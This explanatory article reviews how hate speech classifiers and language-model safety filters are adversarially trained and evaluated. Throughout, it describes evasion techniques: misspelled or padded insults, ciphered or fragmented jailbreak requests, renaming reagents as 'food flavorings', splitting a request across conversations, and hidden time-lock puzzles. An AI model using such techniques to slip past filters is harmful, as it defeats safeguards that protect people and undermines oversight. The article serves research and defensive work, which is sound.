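# What adversarial training of hate speech classifiers teaches about safety filters for language models

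## Two kinds of text filter and how they are trained

A hate speech classifier is a model that scores text for hatefulness, so that a website can block the text or send it to a human moderator. A safety filter is a similar classifier used with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It screens what users type, what the model writes back, or both. People try to get past both kinds of classifier, for example by misspelling an insult or putting a dangerous question inside a story. Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacks against it or an earlier version of it. Researchers have trained hate speech classifiers this way since 2019, and AI companies now do much the same with safety filters.

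### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier typically returns a number between 0 and 1. In an early system, described in *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), this number estimates the fraction of readers who would call a comment a personal attack. Crowd workers labeled 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with at least ten workers per comment. If seven out of ten saw an attack, the comment got the label 0.7. A simple model then learned to predict these labels from the short runs of characters or words in each comment. Its predictions were about as good as the pooled judgment of three crowd workers.

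To turn a score into a decision, a website needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks or flags a text. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for comment software that news sites use, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the software warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator instead of appearing under the article. The classifier doesn't determine the threshold, so a site with very few moderators might prefer 0.95 and accept more abuse.

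Whatever the threshold, there are two ways to be wrong. Take 10,000 comments of which 100 are attacks, close to the 1% rate that Wulczyn and colleagues found on Wikipedia, and suppose a classifier sorts them as follows (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable comments | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

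Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks, here 80 out of 179, or 45%. F1 combines the two into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.57 here. It drops sharply if either precision or recall is poor. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the classifier wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.

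More than half of the comments this invented classifier flags are acceptable, even though its false positive rate is only 1%. Acceptable comments outnumber attacks by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more flags than correctly catching 80% of the attacks. Precision therefore depends heavily on the share of attacks in the test set. To get enough attacks to learn from, Wulczyn and colleagues added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and about 17% of those comments were attacks. On a test set with that share, the same classifier would have a precision of about 94%.

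AI companies often publish a refusal rate instead, which is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks (179 out of 10,000 in the table, or 1.8%). They can measure it on live traffic without labelling anything, but it does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so comparing filters at a single threshold can mislead. AUC and AUPRC avoid this by summarising performance across all thresholds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable text. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall and is the stricter measure when attacks are rare.

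### From word lists to Perspective

The crudest filter is a list of banned words. It misses an insult with a letter changed, and it blocks a victim who quotes the insult to complain about it. By the mid-2010s, researchers had found that a model with no linguistic knowledge, trained on counts of short character or word sequences, did better than hand-made lists. Character sequences also worked better than word sequences in every comparison that Wulczyn and colleagues ran, probably because people spell expletives in so many ways.

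Their project was a collaboration between the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. It led to the best-known classifier in the field, Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free service that scores comments sent in by websites. The main score is for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive someone out of a discussion. That is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion. Perspective has a separate score for "identity attack", which comes closer to hate speech. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that its scores, unlike the Wikipedia model's, do not correspond to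 how many readers would consider a comment toxic.

Developers of these services also moved to transformers, the type of neural network that underlies today's chatbots. They first trained the network on a huge body of general text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of the task. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer that Jigsaw put into service for ten new languages in December 2021. It was trained on web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then fine-tuned on 38 million labelled records. Earlier transformers had split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which fails when someone writes a word in an odd way. The new model took in raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learned how to group them.

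Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and its own mission is changing. The closure is awkward for researchers because Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a standard set of prompts was scored again with a later version, and 49% fewer counted as toxic. Nobody will be able to rerun such a test after the shutdown.

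### Filters around a language model

Developers usually combine an input filter, which scores the user's prompt before the language model answers, with an output filter, which scores the answer before or while the user sees it. If either score exceeds the threshold, the user gets a standard apology. Google's guide for developers recommends such filters even for a model that has safety training and a careful prompt template, because it can still produce harmful output.

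Safety training of that sort teaches the language model to refuse. The same network produces both refusals and answers, so a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block) only has to switch that network from refusing to answering. A filter is a separate classifier with its own threshold, and its owner can retrain it without changing the guarded model. With a filter in place, an attacker has to get a harmful answer from the model and also get the exchange past the filter. The filter takes some extra computing and wrongly blocks some users.

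Three families of filter recur in the research. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter built from Meta's Llama 2 language model. It takes in a list of forbidden categories and a conversation and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) presents filters in three sizes, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, that return a probability for each type of harm so that developers can set their own thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports on input and output filters trained on machine-written examples based on a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

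Sharma and colleagues tested how much filters add to a model that already refuses some harmful requests. On jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons that were held out from training, the model alone refused 14%, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. Adding the classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and took 23.7% more computing. Their output filter works while the answer is still streaming. At every token (a word or a piece of one), it predicts whether the full answer will turn out harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the prediction passes a threshold. The filter also depends on the software around it. When Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype for prize money, one of them seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a domain.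 The apparent success was due to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the text.

Anthropic has since replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that produced it, and then split the work into two stages (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In one version, a classifier that needs little compute scores everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a better one that needs more. Only the second classifier can block an exchange. A false positive at the first stage uses extra compute but doesn't disrupt the user, so that stage's threshold can be very low. The final version, whose first stage uses the guarded model's internal signals, flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic.

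### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training got its standard mathematical form in image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example: the right label stays the same, and the classifier errs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of a robust classifier as

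$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right)$$

Here x is an input and y its correct label, both drawn from the data D. The symbol θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. The change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for each example. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make that loss, averaged over all examples, as small as possible. Without the "max" and the δ, the formula describes ordinary training.

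With images, a computer can do both halves. It changes each picture's pixels step by step to raise the loss, while staying within S. It then trains the network on the altered pictures with their original labels, and attacks the updated network again. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to train networks that, under their strongest attacks, classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly but only 46% of small colour photographs. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

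If the loss is low for every change in S, then no attack within S works, but attacks outside S may still work. For images, S is easy to define as the changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed small amount. No similar limit works for text, because "She is now welcome here" and "She is not welcome here" differ by one letter but mean opposite things, while a good paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. S for text would have to include something like every way of saying the same thing, which nobody can list.

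Researchers can manage a narrow part of it, such as changes in spelling. Lees and colleagues listed readable substitutes for each letter, such as "@" for "a", and swapped letters at random in a set of English comments. Every classifier they tried got worse as the swaps increased. After training on comments with a 30% swap rate, their byte-based model returned to its original AUC of 86.0%, while a rival with a fixed vocabulary stayed 2.1 points below its own starting level. This training still falls short of the formula, because random swaps produce typical members of S and the formula requires the worst one. For anything broader than spelling, researchers have people or other language models search for texts that the classifier gets wrong, then retrain on those texts, with no assurance that they include the worst one.

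### One field's tools in the other

Comment moderation and language model safety have shared tools for years. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used Perspective to score their models' output. The standard procedure was to prompt a model with half-sentences designed to elicit toxic text, then score the completions with Perspective. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, also used Perspective because its flaws were at least well documented. Developers also used it to remove toxic text from training data. Among 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data. Google's guide also offered Perspective as a ready-made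 input and output filter.

Perspective was not very good as a filter for chatbots. On a test set built by Inan and colleagues, its AUPRC was 0.728 on prompts and 0.699 on replies, while Llama Guard's was 0.945 and 0.953. The comparison favored Llama Guard because it had trained on the same categories and Perspective has no category for, say, illegal weapons. But even on violence and hate, the category closest to what Perspective was built to detect, Llama Guard led by 0.857 to 0.578 on prompts. The gap was smaller on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that neither had trained on, where Perspective scored 0.532 and Llama Guard 0.626.

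Inan and colleagues give reasons why a classifier built for comments may work poorly on chatbots. Language models write at a different length and in a different style from people in comment threads, and the harms extend well beyond hate speech. A chatbot filter also has to distinguish a user's request for harmful content from a model's response that provides it. These differences don't settle which lessons from adversarially training hate speech classifiers also apply to filters for language models, and Inan and colleagues themselves cite Emily Dinan's 2019 work on hardening dialogue systems against human attackers.

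## Who must still understand a disguised message

Nobody can list S, the set of changes that an attacker may make to a text, but naming the reader at least defines it. A disguise works if the filter scores the text below the threshold while the intended reader still gets the meaning that should have triggered a block. If x is the plain message and R its intended reader, the possible disguises are

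$$S_R(x) = \{\,x' : R \text{ takes } x' \text{ to mean what } x \text{ means}\,\}$$

An adversarial example is any x′ in this set that the filter lets through. A string of random letters may also get through, but it isn't in the set because no one can understand it. A more skilled reader can decode more disguises, so the set is larger and the filter has more to catch.

Hate speech is meant for people, and few of them will put much effort into decoding a disguised message. With a disguised request to a chatbot, only the model behind the safety filter has to understand the message, and it can decode disguises that most people couldn't.

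### Disguises that people can read

Perspective's website let anyone type in a sentence and see its toxicity score. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, used it to attack nine insulting sample sentences from the site. They changed only the offending words, by doubling a letter ("idiiot"), swapping two letters, putting a dot inside the word ("st.upid") or spacing its letters out. The originals scored between 79% and 91%, and the edited versions between 2% and 20%. The attackers couldn't see inside the classifier, so they tried edits until the score dropped. An edit that worked on a word in one sentence tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of such edits.

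Nine sentences with hand-picked edits prove that such disguises exist, but not how common they are. Perspective was somewhat more robust to random misspellings. Hosseini and colleagues also inserted "not" into the same sentences, and "They are not stupid and ignorant" still scored 84%. This is a false positive rather than a disguise, because the edit changes the message the reader gets.

They proposed three defences but tested none. One was adversarial training on misspelled insults, though they doubted anyone could cover every variant of every word. A spell checker in front of the classifier might catch many edits but cause more false positives. A website could also suspend users whose comments the filter blocks several times, because an attacker needs those failed attempts to find an edit that works.

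Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried the first two on seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research. Their typo program swapped two letters near the middle of a word but kept the first and last letters in place, because psychologists had found readers depend most on those. They also replaced letters with similar-looking digits, split words with a space, removed all spaces, or added 10 to 50 harmless words at the end. The table gives F1 on hateful texts for two of the seven classifiers: the Wikipedia attack classifier, which works on characters, and a neural network trained on tweets, which works on whole words.

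| Edit | Characters: attacked | Characters: retrained | Words: attacked | Words: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.76 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Non-hateful words added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

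Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the classifiers on a training set doubled with edited copies of every text. Retraining worked best against digit substitution, where the same letter always becomes the same digit. It did not help the word-based network when spaces were removed, because a comment without spaces is a single unknown word, and retraining teaches the network only that exact comment. Stripping the spaces from all text, in training and in use, was a simpler remedy for the character-based classifiers and lowered their F1 by at most 0.03. The spell checker did about as well as retraining for the word-based network in the table (0.68 against 0.67) but much worse for another network (0.43 against 0.61).

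Finally, they removed all the spaces and added the word "love". The F1 scores of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or less, and those of the two character-based ones fell to 0.52 and 0.55. They also tried the attack on Perspective, using the nine sentences from the year before. Jigsaw had evidently updated the classifier by then, since the old misspellings now scored between 0.38 and 0.94. The new attack still brought every sentence down to 0.37 or lower.

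The added word works because these classifiers score the text as a whole. Each pleasant word lowers the score, even though one hateful sentence makes a comment hateful whatever surrounds it. A list of banned words is crude but doesn't have this weakness.

Perspective's later record is mixed. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested an updated version on a new adversarial benchmark and found serious failures in several categories of toxicity. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which studies negated sentences, reports no significant improvement since 2017. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2018 retest unless it applies mainly to such sentences.

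Gröndahl and colleagues did not test their edited comments on human readers. They base their claim that people can still read the comments on earlier reading research and their own judgment. The claim is plausible for a swapped letter but less so for a long comment without spaces, which they admit is harder to read. Each further layer of disguise leaves fewer people able to read the message, which limits what a hate speech classifier has to catch.

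### Disguises that only the model can read

A request to a guarded model can be harder to decode than a message meant for impatient human readers. A user can write it in a cipher, scatter it through a computer program or turn it into a riddle, and explain in the same prompt how to decode it. But the attacker also needs an answer, which may itself have to be disguised to get past an output filter. As a harmless example, suppose a bakery's chatbot knows a secret cake recipe and a filter blocks any exchange that reveals it. A customer writes a request in cipher, asking for the recipe with colours in place of the ingredients' names. The model has to decode the request, get the recipe right and apply the colour code, and the customer has to translate the colours back into ingredients.

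Some researchers conclude that a filter weaker than the guarded model must fail. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The guarded model can decode some disguises that the filter can't.
2. Those disguised requests look like innocent ones, so the filter can't just block whatever it fails to decode.
3. The answer can get past the output filter too, in disguise or in pieces.
4. The answer is still good enough to use.

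If all four hold, some harmful exchanges will get through however long the owner trains the filter.

### The gap in ability

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter has to be weaker than the model to be worth having. If the filter were equally capable, its owner could use it in place of the model, and would then have to ask whether the filter itself was safe. A weaker filter is also cheaper to run, which matters because it has to check all the traffic.

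But a filter has a narrower job than the model it guards, because recognising a request for a recipe takes less skill than writing the recipe. Cunningham and colleagues tested a filter built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, guarding the more capable Claude Opus 4. In 226,000 queries, attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One of the two worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The weaker filter did fail, as the argument predicts, but rarely and only after considerable effort by attackers. A filter that uses the guarded model's internal signals further narrows the gap in ability between the two, because it reuses what the model has already computed.

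### Prompts that look innocent

Ball and colleagues proved that blocking every prompt that looks like a cipher, including harmless puzzles, can't always stop disguised messages. For any program that writes varied, innocent prompts, they construct a second program and a matching language model. The second program's prompts make that model produce harmful output, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from the first program's prompts.

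A language model draws each word at random, favoring likelier words, and a string of random bits decides the draw. The construction by Ball and colleagues replaces those bits with an encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution is the decryption key. The bits still look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt reads like an innocent one. The receiving model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter could also recover the bits, but it doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

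The puzzle is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, a product of two secret primes p and q:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

In a toy version with n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. When n has hundreds of digits and t is in the billions, the shortcut is still quick, but everyone else must do billions of squarings. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

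The theorem therefore assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which for this version means that nobody can do the repeated squaring much faster without knowing the primes. Ball and colleagues also prove variants in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the model publishes a key, the proof needs public-key encryption. Both variants rule out any filter that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), even one that runs longer than the model.

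Proofs of this kind depend on their assumptions, and in October 2026 OpenAI refuted an important assumption in complexity theory, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula with three variables per clause. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the result covers 3-SAT and its close relatives but gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman. The algorithm also has no practical use, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses,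 as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. That is far more than any computer can store.

None of this affects Ball and colleagues' theorems, which don't assume the exponential time hypothesis. An attacker could write the search for p and q as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would have more variables than n has binary digits, and the new algorithm would be far slower on it than existing factoring methods. The variants assume only that no polynomial-time method breaks the encryption, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time.

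A practical proof that P = NP would eliminate both one-way functions and the squaring puzzle. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow notes that OpenAI's other October results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, bring such a proof no closer. In early December, he still told readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

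A more immediate worry is that the squaring puzzle may need to be replaced. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. If the weaknesses affect products of two primes, the puzzle will need a replacement. Cryptographers have already built time-lock puzzles that could replace it from a lattice problem called learning with errors. The new US post-quantum standards, several of which rest on related problems, do not share the weaknesses.

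A better objection to the theorem is that it requires a language model built to check every prompt for a hidden puzzle, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that contrived flaws have turned into real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason for caution about a model from an untrusted source, where someone could have planted a decoder. A customer of the bakery, however, is using an ordinary model and needs a disguise that it can already decode. Such disguises usually look odd, which gives a filter some evidence for detecting them.

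### Getting the answer out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) challenge the output filter in *LLM Censorship*. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. A prompt can contain a program that spells out the real request only when it runs, so no filter can judge all such prompts correctly. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard on real machines too.

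The second result allows for texts of limited length. Suppose the bakery's filter permits weather reports and forbids the recipe. There is a code that turns the recipe into a weather report. If the model can apply that code and the customer can reverse it, the customer can recover the recipe from the report, so a consistent filter would have to forbid the report too. The same reasoning applies to any other permitted text, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

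Under the proof, a weather report counts as forbidden if someone might have a key that decodes it into a forbidden message. But the customer usually has to explain the code to the model, and a classifier that reads the whole exchange can read that explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result doesn't apply to checks that combine input and output.

Splitting the request into harmless parts is harder to counter, because it needs no disguise. The customer asks in separate conversations how much flour a cake of a certain size needs, how hot the oven should be and which spices go with pear, then puts the recipe together at home. Each exchange is acceptable, so a filter that checks them separately has no reason to block any. Isaac Asimov used the idea earlier in fiction, where several robots together poison a human through actions that each seem innocent. Even if a filter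 permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", the customer can still ask for the recipe one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations.

The attacker has to know how the parts fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues regard as the main limit on the method. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has in a sense already supplied every forbidden text, but only someone who knows the text can put the letters in order. Splitting therefore helps an expert with a few gaps more than a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. The digit-by-digit version avoids this limit, but its instructions are unusual enough that an input filter could look for them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that model owners should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring can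 connect conversations that a filter checks one at a time.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about outputs, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. In their construction, an answer is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle whose solution is harmful, and the puzzle is only ever solved outside the system. Their everyday example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. Nobody can recognise such harm in time, whereas a user who wants a recipe needs an answer they can read soon after it arrives.

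### What a disguise costs the model

Even if the exchange gets past the filter, the answer may be poor. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two disguises that had beaten Anthropic's older filters. Both split the request into scattered fragments and had the model garble its answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would get 25%.

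*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures such losses as the share of the model's original usefulness that disappears when a jailbreak succeeds. The researchers used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and first made the model refuse them. By that measure, Opus 4 lost 56% and 34% of its accuracy under the two disguises, assuming it refused none of the questions.

This offers less protection against attackers who can check the answers, because they will ask again until one is correct. For attackers who can't, instructions with many steps are close to worthless if a third or more of the steps may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by the result. The two disguises reduced accuracy by such different amounts that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less. Opus 4 is also a model from 2025, and a more capable model may lose less accuracy under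 the same disguise.

An attacker on an ordinary model therefore needs a disguise that is too hard for the filter to decode but easy enough for the model to work well in. The more capable the model is relative to the filter, the more such disguises exist. The theorems do not show how many exist for any real pair of filter and model, and only attacks on that pair can show this.

### Three hard cases

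A misspelled slur fits the reader-based definition well, because people recognise it and the classifier doesn't. But only some readers will recognise a badly mangled word, so understanding has to be measured as the proportion of readers who still see the meaning, much as the Wikipedia labels recorded how many of ten people saw an attack. The same ten people could rate the disguised version, and if most of them no longer see an insult, the classifier has not made a mistake by passing it.

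A coded in-group phrase is harder because it can consist of ordinary words with normal spelling. Members of the group understand it, while outsiders, probably including most moderators, read something harmless. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes a related practice in China, where activists replace censored keywords with words that sound the same, so readers understand the message but keyword filters miss it. The activists used this disguise for free speech, but a hate group can use the same method. A coded phrase counts as an adversarial example if the people who must understand it are its intended readers, the group's members. Ten crowd workers who don't know the code would still label it acceptable, and a classifier retrained on their labels would learn to let it through. The definition is sound here, but applying it requires raters who belong to the intended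 audience or have studied it.

Hardly anyone can read an enciphered request, so whether it counts as an attack depends on whether the guarded model can decode it. If the model can't, the text is gibberish and the filter does no harm by passing it. The correct label for the same text can therefore change when the owner upgrades the model, so old training data needs checking against each new model. A model may also decode the request but answer it incorrectly. The text is then an adversarial example by the definition above, because the model understood it, but the attacker has gained nothing. For safety filters, the definition must also require that the answer be useful to the person who asked.

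## What the filter gets to read

A disguised message still contains its meaning, hidden in the wording. In a conversation, an attacker may not need a disguise, because the reader remembers the earlier messages and plain, harmless words can carry the meaning. A filter that scores one message at a time cannot recover it.

### Lines that are harmless alone

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had already hardened a classifier for single messages through three rounds of attack and retraining. In each game, crowd workers could score up to five points by writing offensive messages that the classifier marked as safe, with two tries per point. By the third round, they averaged 1.6 points.

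The researchers then showed workers part of a friendly chat between two strangers and asked for an offensive next line. The classifier still scored only that line. The average rose from 1.6 to 2.89, even though the classifier had been retrained once more in between. In one chat, someone who loves cooking asks whether the other person cooks, and the other says they do on occasion but prefer to read. The worker's next line was "reading the menu doesnt count". The new attacks averaged 37 characters, down from 46 in the third round, because the chat supplied part of the insult.

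The size of the jump is uncertain. Dinan and colleagues also report that the share of messages getting past the classifiers rose from 18.3% to 76.8%. With two independent tries per point, a share of 18.3% would give a score of 5 × (1 − 0.817²) ≈ 1.7, close to the reported 1.6. But a share of 76.8% would give 4.7, far above the reported 2.89. The attacks became easier by both measures.

More training on single messages can't solve this. Suppose a message m turns up in many conversations and is offensive in a share q(m) of them. A classifier that reads only m gives it the same score every time, so it must block all of these messages or none. Its error rate on m is therefore at least

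$$\min\bigl(q(m),\; 1-q(m)\bigr)$$

If the line about the menu is an insult in 300 conversations out of 1,000, blocking it everywhere causes 700 false positives, and allowing it everywhere misses 300 insults. More training data can only steer the classifier toward the smaller error. An attacker will prefer lines that are nearly always innocent, because a website that blocked them would mostly be blocking innocent messages.

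Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 of the new attacks, mixed them with nine times as many harmless replies, and trained classifiers with and without the preceding chat. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) on offensive messages, averaged over five training runs.

| Classifier | Reply only | Reply and chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| Transformer with reply and chat marked | 59.0 | 66.4 |

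The simplest classifier, which represents a text as the average of its words, got worse with context because the words of the earlier chat outweighed those of the reply. The best one marks each word as part of the reply or the earlier chat. A classifier therefore has to be built to use the context as well as receive it. Even the best result is well below the 83.4 that the same type of transformer reached on Wikipedia comments.

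### Why ordinary traffic hides the problem

Context seems to matter much less when nobody is attacking. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of crowd workers and showed only one group the preceding comment and the discussion title. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it. They then collected labels for another 20,000 comments and trained a range of classifiers on them, but found no evidence that context improved performance. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which left the classifiers few examples to learn from.

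Later work qualifies this result. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), context mostly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, so a classifier without it may wrongly block people as well as miss insults. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) tested Perspective with and without the preceding post and concluded that the benefit of context may be visible only among posts whose meaning depends strongly on it.

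These findings are compatible with the dialogue experiment because Pavlopoulos and colleagues sampled ordinary comments, while Dinan's workers looked for the few lines that depend on context. A website that tested a context-reading classifier only on ordinary comments might decide that the classifier wasn't worth the trouble, and attackers could keep posting abuse that is recognizable only in context.

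### Reading the request with the reply

Anthropic's first filters for Claude had a similar gap, because one classifier read the prompt and another read only the reply. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a dangerous reply looked like harmless cooking advice to a filter that couldn't see the prompt. The error bound applies here too, because some people do want to know about food flavorings.

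The input filter could miss a request scattered through computer code, because the complete request might never appear in the prompt. But some disguised replies can be understood without the request. For example, anyone who recognises a standard encoding can decode a reply written in it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which works in three steps:

1. It scores the prompt before the guarded model answers.
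2. As the model generates its reply, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, each time together with the prompt and the reply so far. The system stores the computation for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.
3. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply.

Giving the classifier the model's reply along with the request also helps against requests scattered in fragments. To answer one, the model often has to reassemble the fragments in its reply, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their existing input classifier and needed no special training.

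Attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query as before, and the refusal rate on real traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Raising the threshold would have reduced refusals but missed more attacks, so an improvement in both suggests that the classifier had better information. But context may not explain the whole improvement, because the old output filter was a smaller language model than the one that now reads the replies. The larger model is also why the new system cost about 50% more to run. Dinan's comparison isolates the effect of context better because the same network classified the replies with and without the chat.

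Extra context can also mislead a classifier. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests language models that rate the safety of replies. In one example, a model was asked to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as panic. The model translated it accurately and added no warning. Some judges relied on how harmless the task seemed instead of what the translation said. Irrelevant material seems to be less of a problem. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), it barely changed most judges' performance. Background that explained the request helped consistently on one test set and made no significant difference on another.

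### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

Anthropic's two-stage design, or cascade, saves compute because the second classifier, which uses more compute than the first, rarely runs. In the initial version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second. If the two use 1 and 3 units per exchange and the first passes on a tenth of the traffic, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for running the second classifier on everything.

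The second classifier in such a cascade can't catch anything the first one fails to pass on. If the first passes on 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, so the first classifier's threshold has to be low.

Google DeepMind uses a different rule. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, let the cheap classifier decide clear cases in both directions. If p(S) is its score for a prompt S, and τ₁ and τ₂ are a low and a high threshold, the decision is

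$$
f(S)=\begin{cases}
\text{allow} & \text{if } p(S)\le \tau_1\\
\text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p(S) < \tau_2\\
\text{block} & \text{if } p(S)\ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

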